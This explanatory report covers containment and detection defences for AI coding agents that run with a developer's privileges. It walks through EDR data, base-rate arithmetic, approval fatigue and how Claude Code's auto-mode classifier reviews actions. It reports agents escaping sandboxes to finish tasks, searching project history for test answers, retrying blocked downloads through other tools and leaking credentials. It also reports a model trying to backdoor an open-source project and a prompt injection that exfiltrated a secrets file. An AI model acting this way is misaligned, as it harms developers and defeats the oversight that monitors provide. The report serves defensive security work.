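# Containment and detection as defences for AI coding agents that run with a developer's privileges

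## What can a coding agent do on a developer's machine, and what are containment and detection?

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it finishes a task or needs an answer from its user. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and GitHub Copilot CLI. A developer usually starts one from a terminal on their own computer. Unless restricted, the agent then has the developer's privileges, so it can read, change, run or connect to anything the logged-in user can, including stored keys and tokens. Defences against the harm it could do fall into two broad groups, containment and detection. Containment limits what the agent can reach, regardless of why it tries. Detection judges whether content or an action is harmful, in order to block it or raise an alert.

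*Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of GitHub Copilot CLI that became public in October 2026. Researchers at the security company Adversa AI ran the agent in autopilot mode, in which it carries out steps without stopping to ask, and had it read one web page that contained hidden instructions. Twenty-eight seconds later, the researchers' server received the contents of `.env.prod`, a file where many projects keep the passwords and keys of their live systems. Nothing on the screen showed that a file had left the machine.

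The result depended on which model was running. One carried out the attack in 50% of attempts, and two others refused it. The 50% figure comes from one team's trial of one page and would not carry over to another attack or a later model. A user who leaves model selection on Auto neither chooses nor sees which model they get. GitHub declined to treat the report as a vulnerability, saying that the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content. That is a demanding standard, since developers read unfamiliar documentation, bug reports and packages all day. The agent could reach the secrets file and the outside server whichever model was running, even when the model refused the attack.

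### The agent loop and the access it inherits

The harness is the program around the model that runs its tool calls and enforces its permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex CLI. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends this prompt to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a request to run a shell command. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the command on the developer's machine, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message instead. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

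The model normally runs in a data centre and has no direct access to the developer's machine. It produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions. Before the harness executes an action, software can refuse it, restrict it or ask the user to approve it. Many of the available controls work at this point.

The loop also lets outsiders add to the model's input. In one of Bolin's examples, the model requests a project's README file, and the harness adds the file's text to the prompt, whoever wrote it. Codex attaches roles to the messages in a prompt, so that the model should, for instance, give more weight to messages from the system's developer than to those from the user. But the model learned this ranking in training, and the harness cannot enforce it.

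An operating system decides what a program may do mainly from the account it runs under. The harness runs under the developer's account, as do the commands it starts and any programs those commands start. The system's ordinary permission check does not distinguish a command the developer typed from one the model chose. Codex runs by default with a real user's permissions, so "it can do everything the user can do", as Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. OpenAI then restricts some of this access. In its default mode, Codex may read files almost anywhere but may write only inside the workspace, the project folder in which the agent is meant to work, and it has no internet access unless the user grants it. GitHub warns in its documentation that with automatic approval on, Copilot CLI has the same access to files as its user and can run any shell command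 the user can.

A developer's privileges give a coding agent a lot of access. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists secrets commonly found on a developer's machine: API keys in environment variables (settings that every program started from a terminal can read), cloud credentials in the `~/.aws` folder, tokens in `.env` files, and SSH keys that give access to other servers. Permission to write files can matter as much as permission to read them. The shell automatically runs files such as `~/.zshrc` whenever the developer opens a terminal, so an agent that edits one can make commands run long after its own session ends.

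The agent has the developer's network access, and some of its actions are recorded under the developer's name. If the laptop can reach a company's internal servers, so can the agent. When Copilot opens a pull request (a proposed change to a shared codebase), GitHub marks the user as the author. Moving the agent off the laptop does not by itself restrict its network access. According to the networking company Tailscale, cited by Heaton, Codex Cloud runs on OpenAI's servers but could by default reach nearly everything on a customer's private network once the customer connected it.

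Vendors start with this much access because a coding agent has to work on the developer's real files, using the shell, Git, package managers, build tools and whatever else the project needs. Without any of this access, it could do little more than suggest code for someone else to run.

### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks into misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model and attacks from outside.

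A malicious user, such as an employee who wants to damage a system, can tell the agent to do it. Carelessness is more common. A user may ask the agent to get around a check they find annoying, or approve a destructive command they do not understand. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) describes a large-scale example. Claude Code saves the commands a user has approved, including any passwords in them. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials exposed this way across 1,994 public repositories. Many of the people who published those files probably did not know what was in them, so some of the fault lies with the tool's design.

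Model misbehaviour covers harmful actions that nobody requested. An overeager model goes further than its user wanted in order to finish the task. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a job, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. A mistaken model misjudges the situation, for example by taking a shared database for a test copy or somebody else's branch of the code for its own. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, read all the variables set on the computer and leaked live passwords. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that agents posted internal images from more than 300 organisations, including billing records, where anyone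 could see them.

This category remains as models improve. More capable models are less likely to misread a situation, but according to Anthropic they are also better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

A misaligned model, in the strict sense, pursues a goal of its own. In an engineering post, Anthropic wrote that it had not seen this in practice, though it checks every model for it before release. More recently, The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) described 34 hours of attempts by an Anthropic model to plant a backdoor in other people's software. Misalignment and overeagerness can be hard to tell apart, because the visible evidence in both cases is an action that no one asked for.

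Outside attackers can use prompt injection, which is possible only because the agent relies on a language model. In prompt injection, an attacker's instructions reach the model, usually inside content it reads, and redirect it. The Copilot CLI test was an example. The instructions can sit in a web page, a repository, a pull request, a project's recorded history or the output of a connected tool, and an attacker can also persuade a user to paste them in. Vetting the tool is not enough to prevent this, because a sound connector to GitHub will still deliver a README that contains malicious instructions. The software developer Simon Willison distinguishes prompt injection from accidental damage, such as deleting the wrong files, and worries more about prompt injection. Accidents do not involve an adversary who studies the defences and tries again.

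Attackers also use conventional malware, and some of it now takes advantage of agents. Heaton describes a worm that infected more than 400 packages in npm, the public library of JavaScript code. It steals cloud keys from developers' machines and plants commands that run whenever someone opens a project or starts an AI coding session.

### Two questions about the same action

An agent might open a credentials file and send its contents to an unfamiliar server because a hostile user told it to, because the model made a mistake, or because it followed an injected instruction. The same action could also be legitimate, if the developer is setting up a new server and has asked the agent to copy the keys to it.

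Containment limits what the agent can reach. Someone sets these limits before the session begins, and they stay the same regardless of what the agent has read or is trying to achieve. In the Copilot CLI test, containment would have meant keeping the production secrets off the machine or out of the files the agent could read, or blocking connections to any server outside an approved list. The usual tool is a sandbox, an execution environment whose limits the operating system or a virtual machine enforces from outside the process.

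Detection requires a person or system to judge whether particular content or a particular action is harmful. In the same test, a filter might have recognised the web page as an attack, or a monitor might have flagged the upload. The refusals by two of the models also count as detection, because each was a judgement about the instructions the model had received. A different model judged differently about half the time. Anthropic makes much the same distinction when it says that training, system prompts and classifiers shape what an agent tends to do but don't limit what it is able to do.

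Whether a control counts as containment or detection does not depend on when it acts. Approval prompts, which are requests that the user allow one action before it runs, stop the agent until the user responds. They still count as detection because the user's judgment determines whether the action goes ahead. Automatic reviewers, which are separate models that allow or block the agent's proposed actions in place of the user, also count as detection.

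An approval can also cover commands the user never assessed. GitHub explains that if Copilot CLI asks to delete one file with `rm` and the user approves that tool for the rest of the session, the agent can then run any `rm` command without asking, including one that deletes everything in the folder.

A command denylist is harder to classify, but it is best thought of as crude, predictable detection. With Copilot CLI, a user can allow every tool and then forbid `rm` and `git push`. These rules are fixed, so the only judgement comes before the agent starts work, when someone tries to name the bad commands. The list fails in the same way as a detector, by not recognising something harmful. For example, a short Python script can delete files without calling `rm`. NVIDIA points out that once a permitted command has started another program, a harness that checks only commands cannot monitor or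 control what that program does.

An allowlist names the commands, paths or destinations an agent may use, and by default anything else is refused or needs approval. This is closer to containment, provided that something outside the agent enforces the list and the permitted items are narrow. An allowlist of commands that includes Python permits nearly anything Python can do. Some settings also sound like boundaries but don't work as boundaries. Copilot CLI's "trusted directories" control where it may read and change files, but GitHub calls the scoping heuristic and does not guarantee protection for files outside them. GitHub's newer documentation on allowing tools advises users to consider a local or cloud sandbox before they give the agent blanket permission.

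Many products combine containment and detection. For example, a sandbox may block network access but let the user approve exceptions, so the boundary is only as reliable as the user's judgement. Containment also doesn't prevent harm inside the permitted area, so an agent that is allowed to edit the workspace can still destroy the files in it.

### Miss rate, false-alarm rate and blast radius

Detectors make two kinds of error. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful items that a detector lets through. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless items that it flags. These rates have different denominators, which matters a great deal when harmful actions are rare.

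Suppose a team's agents take 10,000 actions in a month, 10 of them harmful. A detector with a 10% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate checks every action. It catches nine of the harmful actions and misses one, but it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Only nine of the roughly 109 alerts, or about 8%, are real, even though both error rates seem low. Making the detector stricter would lower the miss rate but cause more false alarms, and making it more lenient would do the reverse.

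The harm from the one missed action depends on the blast radius, the most damage a failure could do given what the agent can reach. Suppose the missed command uploads every credential it can find. If the agent has the full privileges of a developer who looks after live systems, the attacker may get the production database and the keys to other servers. If the agent can read only a workspace that holds the password to a test database, the same miss by the same detector gives the attacker just the test database and the project's source code.

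If one could put the blast radius into money, the expected loss over the month would be at most

*harmful actions × miss rate × blast radius*

which here is 10 × 0.1 × blast radius, or one full blast radius. Better detection reduces the second factor and tighter containment the third. Anthropic reports that safeguards and training have steadily made failures less likely, while the potential damage has grown with the models' abilities and access. Its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company says it would have rejected out of hand a year earlier.

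## Can endpoint security software tell a hijacked agent from a working one?

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software watches processes on a computer for signs of an intruder. If a company runs it on developers' laptops, it also monitors the coding agents there, even if nobody planned for it. EDR can often show that an agent did something risky, but it is much worse at showing whether an attacker was behind the action, because an agent doing ordinary work runs many of the same commands as an intruder.

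### How EDR works

The term "endpoint detection and response" (EDR) dates from 2013, according to *An Empirical Assessment of Endpoint Security Systems Against Advanced Persistent Threats* (2021). EDR extends antivirus software by raising alerts on unusual behaviour as well as on known malicious files. *Carbon Filter* (2024) describes one such product, Carbon Black Cloud. A sensor on the computer records events, and a backend service applies expert-written rules, looks up each process's reputation, and filters and groups the alerts. If the backend recognises a known malicious process, it sends the sensor a command to kill that process. Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that investigates alerts, can search the recorded events for more detail.

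Many rules depend on process ancestry, meaning which program started which. A document editor that starts a shell is a classic warning sign. Rules can also match the command itself. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) quotes a public rule that fires when `certutil`, a Windows tool for managing certificates, runs with an option that encodes a file, because attackers can use it to disguise stolen data. The software can also check the reputation of a file or web address, meaning how widely known it is and whether anyone has linked it to malware. Vendors commonly label their rules using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' aims and methods, with categories such as credential access and persistence (keeping access to a machine).

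### Why a working agent looks like an intruder

These rules work best on programs that do a narrow range of things. Hernández and Lo Prete point out in *AI coding agents are running on your machines* (2026) that an agent's behaviour depends on its prompt, which changes with every task, so there is no stable baseline to compare it with. They recorded agents' system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. In one session, the agent went through its loop five times in 10 seconds. The developer saw one response, but the system logged 64 program launches, several outbound connections and a process tree several levels deep.

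Process ancestry does not help much in telling a hijacked agent from a working one. Claude Code and Cursor are legitimate programs from known vendors, and developers install them to run shells, `git`, `curl` and Python. If an injected instruction makes the agent upload a file, the upload has the same trusted parent process as the agent's legitimate work. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) reports a test in which tracing each change back to the process that made it identified the responsible agent in all 21 attacks and all 21 matched clean runs. The trace therefore did not distinguish attacks from legitimate work. An anomaly detector in the same study, which looks for unfamiliar patterns of system calls, flagged 26 of 28 clean runs.

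*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) formalises a related problem. A detector that uses only behaviour must give the same verdict on two programs that behave identically. The paper is about detecting agents that employees have installed without permission, and the "behavioural twin" of such an agent is the same script talking to an ordinary web service instead of a language model. Two simple behavioural rules flagged every twin in the paper's test.

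The argument also applies to hijacking, where a hijacked session and a working one may involve the same agent, parent process and model provider. The sessions may differ only in why the agent acted, and an EDR sensor does not record the prompt or the model's reasoning. But Canale and Soulis acknowledge that, in their own case, real programs are rarely identical and a detector could use finer details such as timing. A hijacked agent may also contact a server that no working session would have reason to contact.

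Agents also try another tool when the first one fails. Human intruders do this too, and it used to help analysts tell a live attacker from a simple script. Sophos's *When AI agents look like attackers* describes Codex trying to download the genuine Python installer from python.org on a Windows machine. It began with `certutil`, which Sophos's software blocked. Codex tried several variations over about ten minutes, all blocked, then switched to `bitsadmin`, another built-in Windows tool that attackers use for downloads. A different rule blocked that too.

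### What the alerts consist of

The Codex incident comes from seven days of Windows data that Sophos collected in June 2026. Sophos counted machines rather than events, so one agent repeatedly retrying a command would not dominate the results. Credential access made up 56.2% of the activity its rules blocked, and execution, which covers running code in suspicious ways, made up 28.8%.

The credential rule that fires most often, with 42.6% of that category, detects a process decrypting the passwords and cookies that a browser has stored. GStack, a popular set of add-on skills for coding agents, can trigger it because its browsing skill uses PowerShell to decrypt browser data so that the agent can automate a browser session. Sophos considers the example it shows almost certainly benign but still thinks the rule was right to fire. In another case, Claude Code, running with its permission checks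 turned off, shut down the user's browser, ran a script that read the browser's credential store, and listed the passwords held by Windows. Sophos says the password listing alone would be enough to get an analyst on a call.

Hits on the rules that record activity without blocking it were distributed differently. Evasion accounted for 38.5% of them, and command and control (communication that resembles an attacker steering a compromised machine) for 34.0%.

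These percentages describe the mix of rules that fired. They cannot be turned into a false-alarm rate because they do not show how many agents or machines set off no rule. Sophos also did not establish a harmless explanation for all the flagged behaviour. For instance, Cursor tried to place a script in the Windows startup folder, and Sophos could not confirm the script's purpose.

In *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, Fishbein (2026) reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from many companies, using data from Intezer, a security company that automates alert triage. Roughly 73,000 of the alerts, or 0.43%, related to AI tools, and the monthly number of these rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Fishbein classed 94.1% of the AI-related alerts as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks, such as an agent running without permission checks, and 0.02% as real attacks.

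That last figure comes to about 15 alerts. The confirmed attacks were mostly or entirely phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait, and none involved a company's own agent. Intezer's system closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts automatically, sent 5.4%, or about 3,900, to a human analyst, and flagged the rest for follow-up.

Attackers may rarely have hijacked agents at these companies, but the data would look much the same if some hijackings had triggered no rule, or had triggered one and then been mistaken for routine developer work. Severity labels would not have helped to find them, because 55% of all the verdicts marked critical came from a single detection at one customer, which was triggered by a coding agent setting up a shell environment.

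### Evidence that EDR can pick out real trouble

Elastic, another security company, investigated a developer's Mac in July 2026 and learned considerably more from its alerts. Its analysts were led to the machine by both a web domain with a bad reputation and a group of related behaviour alerts. By combining these two lines of inquiry, they reconstructed a sequence of events that no single rule covered.

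Claude Code was running with an option that reduced its permission checks. Shells it started repeatedly tried a login page at a temporary public address, sent a username and password once the page responded, and pulled spending figures from the application behind it. The session then opened a Cloudflare tunnel, which gives a program on a laptop a public web address without changing the firewall. It then installed LaunchAgents, files that make macOS start programs automatically, so that the tunnels and the application would start again after a reboot.

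On its own, the login loop might have looked like malware checking in with its operator. The whole sequence had a plausible innocent explanation, that somebody was using an agent to publish a dashboard from their own laptop and test it. Elastic could not rule out something worse and recommends recording both explanations. The alerts were still useful, because exposing a local admin application to the internet is dangerous whoever decided to do it. But even a good reconstruction did not show whether the agent was doing what its user wanted.

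Huntress's *Codex Red* describes a case with confirmed attackers. In March 2026 a developer asked Codex why their Linux machine's fans were so loud. The cause was a hidden cryptocurrency miner, but Codex suggested slowing the processor, and the noise stopped. Later that day the developer installed Huntress's EDR software. It detected intruders downloading and running scripts and, later, collecting keys and deleting logs. It also flagged a harmless command that Codex had written to check a local web application.

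Huntress analysts had to read Codex's session logs and chat history and match the timestamps to separate the agent's activity from the intruders'. They describe this work as necessary but time-consuming. The intruders appear to have come in through a flaw in a web application, and they ran their own malware. The case therefore shows EDR catching a conventional attack amid an agent's activity, which is easier than recognising that the agent itself has been hijacked.

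King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide more controlled evidence in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. They ran Claude Code in containers and collected 4,047 sessions, some with attacks delivered through tampered tools, files, web pages and other routes. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen malicious session above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

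The default rules of Falco, a widely used open-source monitor for Linux, scored 0.565 and 0.572 in two versions of the test, barely better than guessing. The median harmless session matched the median malicious one on the most informative system-call features, and the two kinds of session differed only at the extremes. Detectors trained on agent sessions did much better. The best, a small language model fine-tuned on summaries of system calls, scored 0.922 on types of attack absent from its training data.

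So system activity contains evidence of hijacking, and the default rules performed poorly partly because they were written for server workloads. But some attacks leave little trace in system activity. When an attacker manipulated the text that the agent retrieved, detectors averaged 0.906 using the conversation and tool descriptions but only 0.703 using system calls.

### Rare attacks and the base-rate problem

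Most alerts can be false when harm is rare, as in the earlier example of 10,000 actions, and a good AUROC does not prevent this. Suppose an attacker hijacks one session in 10,000, and a rule fires on 90% of hijacked sessions and 1% of harmless ones. In a million sessions, the rule gives 90 true alerts from the 100 hijacked sessions and 9,999 false alerts from the 999,900 harmless ones, so about one alert in 112 is real. At five minutes per alert, an analyst would spend around 840 hours finding those 90.

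The general formula is

*share of alerts that are real = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)*

where *p* is the share of sessions that are hijacked, *d* is the share of hijacked sessions that the rule catches (one minus the miss rate), and *f* is the false-alarm rate. Raising *d* from 90% to 100% would add only ten true alerts to the pile. Lowering *f* makes far more difference:

| False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
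|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson made this argument about the intrusion detection systems that preceded EDR. He considered a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, its false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false-alarm rate, a more realistic detection rate of 70% would lower that share to about 58%. With one false alarm per 1,000 records, the share would fall to around 2%.

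Axelsson also considered how false alarms affect the people who answer them. Studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships suggested that most would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false. No equivalent experiments existed for computer intrusions when he wrote, so he was extrapolating from those settings.

The result depends heavily on *p*, and one in 10,000 is an assumption. If attackers hijacked one session in 100, almost half of the same rule's alerts would be correct. That rate could be realistic for a team under sustained attack, but nothing in Intezer's data suggests that it is normal.

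Test results tend to hide how many false alerts a detector would raise in use, because researchers put far more attacks in their test sets than a security operations centre would see. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, checked eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. They also recalculated results for rarer attacks, using detectors that read records of an agent's tool calls. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but with 2% of sessions hijacked, it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If one session in 10,000 were hijacked, the same error rates would give about 2,500 false alerts for every true one.

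Two newer detectors each raised no false alarms in one small test. *AgentSpy* (2026) applies fixed rules to an agent's system calls. It caught 14 of 18 malicious actions and raised no alerts in the 32 runs without a malicious action. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that also reads the logs agents keep of their prompts and reasoning. It detected 67% of attacks and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks. On AgentDojo, a public prompt injection benchmark, it caught every attack but raised three false alarms across 93 tasks.

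At the usual 95% confidence level, zero false alarms in 32 tests is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 9%. Zero in 260 is compatible with a rate as high as just over 1%, about the same as in the example above. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, a team would need around 30,000 harmless sessions without an alert.

### Tuning the rules to agents

Vendors wrote these rules before coding agents existed and can now adjust them. Sophos has already changed one rule, more than five years old, that kept firing on the way agents format PowerShell commands. Fishbein recommends that every SOC start by tuning its noisiest old detections, some of which were wrong about AI activity more than 80% of the time.

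In its report on the Sophos data, The Hacker News suggests limiting noisy execution rules according to the agent's parent process, its workspace or the reputation of the site it downloads from. It would leave the credential rules on, since reading a browser's passwords is no safer when an agent does it.

Excluding activity based on its parent process and working folder would remove many false alarms, but it would also exclude a hijacked agent, which has the same parent process and works in the same folder as before. If a security team set its software to ignore `certutil` downloads started by Codex, the Python installer would raise no alert, but neither would malware that Codex fetched because of an injected instruction. Excluding only downloads from python.org would avoid this, but a download from another legitimate site would trigger the rule until someone added that site too.

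Broad exclusions are also easy to forget. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a large public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years. A program without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of the exclusions based on a file path just by choosing the right filename. These shared rules were mostly written for other purposes, and a company's private tuning for coding agents may be more careful. But the incentives are similar, because a noisy rule gives somebody a reason to add an exclusion and it is rarely anyone's job to remove it.

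Hernández and Lo Prete write rules specifically for agents, based on an attack's outcome rather than how it arrived. Their rules fire when an agent reads sensitive files, when an outside process touches the folder where an agent keeps its tokens, or when someone starts an agent with its safety controls off. The rules can catch a new form of prompt injection, provided it ends in one of those actions.

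Detection rules still need exceptions, because working agents do some of the things they flag. Elastic's rules flagged a command that printed Claude Code's own login token from the Mac's keychain, which is documented behaviour for that program. Fishbein describes an agent that wrote out every secret in a keychain because it needed one token. An analyst would want to know about that even though no attacker was involved.

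The four attacks that *AgentSpy* missed were all backdoor attacks, and they show the limits of fixed rules. Adding a remote, a new destination to which Git can send code, is harmful in some tasks and routine in others, so detecting the harmful cases requires a custom rule for the task. A rule that blocked every new remote would avoid the need to tell these cases apart, but it would also block developers whose agents had a good reason to add one.

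Fishbein also advises companies to run agents in a container or virtual machine. This contains the agent and helps analysts tell its actions from the user's, but EDR on the host cannot see the processes inside a virtual machine.

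## How reliable are approval prompts and automatic reviewers?

Approval prompts and automatic reviewers can use information that an EDR sensor lacks, because the user knows what they asked for and an automatic reviewer can read the request. In the largest test so far, people still approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. Automatic reviewers do much better on plainly dangerous commands, but they let through most actions that are harmful only because they cross a limit the user never stated.

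### Approval fatigue

In manual mode, Claude Code shows an approval prompt before most commands, file edits and network requests, which can mean dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. Users who see that many tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue.

Users approved 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates do not prove that users are careless, because most of the commands an agent proposes are harmless. If 97% of them were, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work, which suggests that they read some requests properly. But a harmless plan may still not be what the user wants, so users would probably reject a larger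 share of plans than of single commands even if they read both with the same care.

Developers' own accounts are better evidence of inattention. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

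Developers who knew about the risks did not check more carefully either. Of those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without a close look, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and face more prompts. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or the reading of secrets without checking. The figures are self-reported, and the researchers recruited through LinkedIn and a paid survey platform, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

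For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. How closely people checked a request depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. The researchers advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may be tired of answering.

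### How auto mode reviews an action

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with an automatic reviewer, which Anthropic calls the classifier. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026. Interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code now start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *permission modes* page of Claude Code's documentation.

The first check is a probe on Anthropic's servers that scans web pages, files and command output for signs of prompt injection before the agent reads them. If the probe finds any, it still passes the content to the agent, but adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and return to what the user asked for.

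The harness sorts each action the agent proposes into one of three tiers. Actions in the first tier run without review. They include file reads, searches and other operations that cannot change anything, and actions that the user's rules allow. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as one allowing every Python command.

The second tier covers edits to files in the workspace, which also run without review because developers can inspect them later through version control. Certain protected files are now exceptions. Everything else falls into the third tier and goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the workspace.

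Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. It first gives a single yes-or-no answer on whether to block an action, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the answer is yes, the classifier reads the same material again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. Limiting this slower stage to those actions keeps costs down.

More than twenty default rules describe what to block, including deleting cloud storage in bulk, searching for usable credentials, turning off logging and force-pushing, which overwrites the history of a shared project. A user can authorise many of these actions, but the request has to cover the action itself. "Clean up my branches" does not authorise the agent to delete a whole batch of them, and permission for a force-push currently has to name the branch. Anthropic has also put leaking code or secrets in a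 category that the classifier should never approve, so a user who wants to send them somewhere has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and now the project's standing instructions for Claude. It does not read the agent's explanations, because the agent could use them to persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that a branch belongs to the agent. It also does not read tool outputs, where injected instructions usually arrive. If a file contains an instruction to post `.env` to an unfamiliar address, the classifier does not receive that text, but it can still recognise that the user did not ask for the upload.

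Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's explanations and the tool outputs made the classifier do worse on a test set of overeager actions. When the classifier read only tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. A drawback of the chosen design is that if an agent cancels job `abc123`, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job ID or invented it.

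An agent can also delegate work to a subagent, which receives the agent's instructions as if they came from a user. Without an extra check, anything the agent delegated would look authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts and each action the subagent takes. It reviews the whole job again at the end, in case the subagent was hijacked by something it read.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and an instruction to find a safer approach instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the harness prompts the user to decide. Unattended runs originally ended at that point. In current versions, the action stays blocked but the agent continues, so a hijacked agent running unattended can keep looking for an action the classifier will allow.

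### Anthropic's first measurements

Anthropic published results for the classifier in March 2026, using one set of harmless actions and two sets of harmful ones.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees | False-alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

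The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also causes most of the misses. The first stage alone would have blocked about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary calls instead of 40, and few developers would accept that. Because a blocked agent only has to try again, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% is tolerable even in long sessions.

The 17% miss rate is the figure most relevant to everyday use and also the least precise. It represents about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic selected actions that an employee had refused or somebody had later flagged, so the sample leaves out any harmful action that nobody noticed.

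In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified an action such as a force-push or a deletion as dangerous, but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to force-push. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval of a similar action as permission for the next. Approval fatigue is therefore a problem for automatic reviewers too, because a careless approval can later count as evidence of what the user wants. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to fix these errors, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

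Anthropic described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had been running Claude Code with no checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. Anthropic has since tested how carefully people review Claude Code's actions.

### People and auto mode on the same commands

In a study reported in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

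The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

Auto mode blocked 937 commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six that auto mode allowed, so adding them as a second check behind auto mode would have raised the number caught to just 943. That leaves 110 commands that got past both.

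The study favours auto mode in several ways. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it, so a developer looking after a live database might be more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and because they were swapped in from outside, the earlier work probably gave little reason to think the user wanted them. That makes them easier to catch for a classifier that mostly misses dangerous actions when it misjudges whether the user agreed to them. Anthropic gave no false-alarm rates for the experiment, so we don't know how often the testers or auto mode would have stopped harmless work. Still, these limits would have to account for a very large gap, and the decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue.

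People can do much better with fewer prompts and some practice. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of everyday tasks such as email and purchases. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's results imply that participants who approved or rejected each action separately stopped about 60% of the overreach, and that an automatic reviewer stopped about 54%. Those participants answered 18 prompts rather than hundreds, and had practised judging similar actions beforehand.

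Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules stopped only about 40% of the overreach because most of them just postponed the decision. Participants could have chosen "never", but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent did ask, they approved most of the overreach.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Serious harm, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, occurred without an explicit request in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

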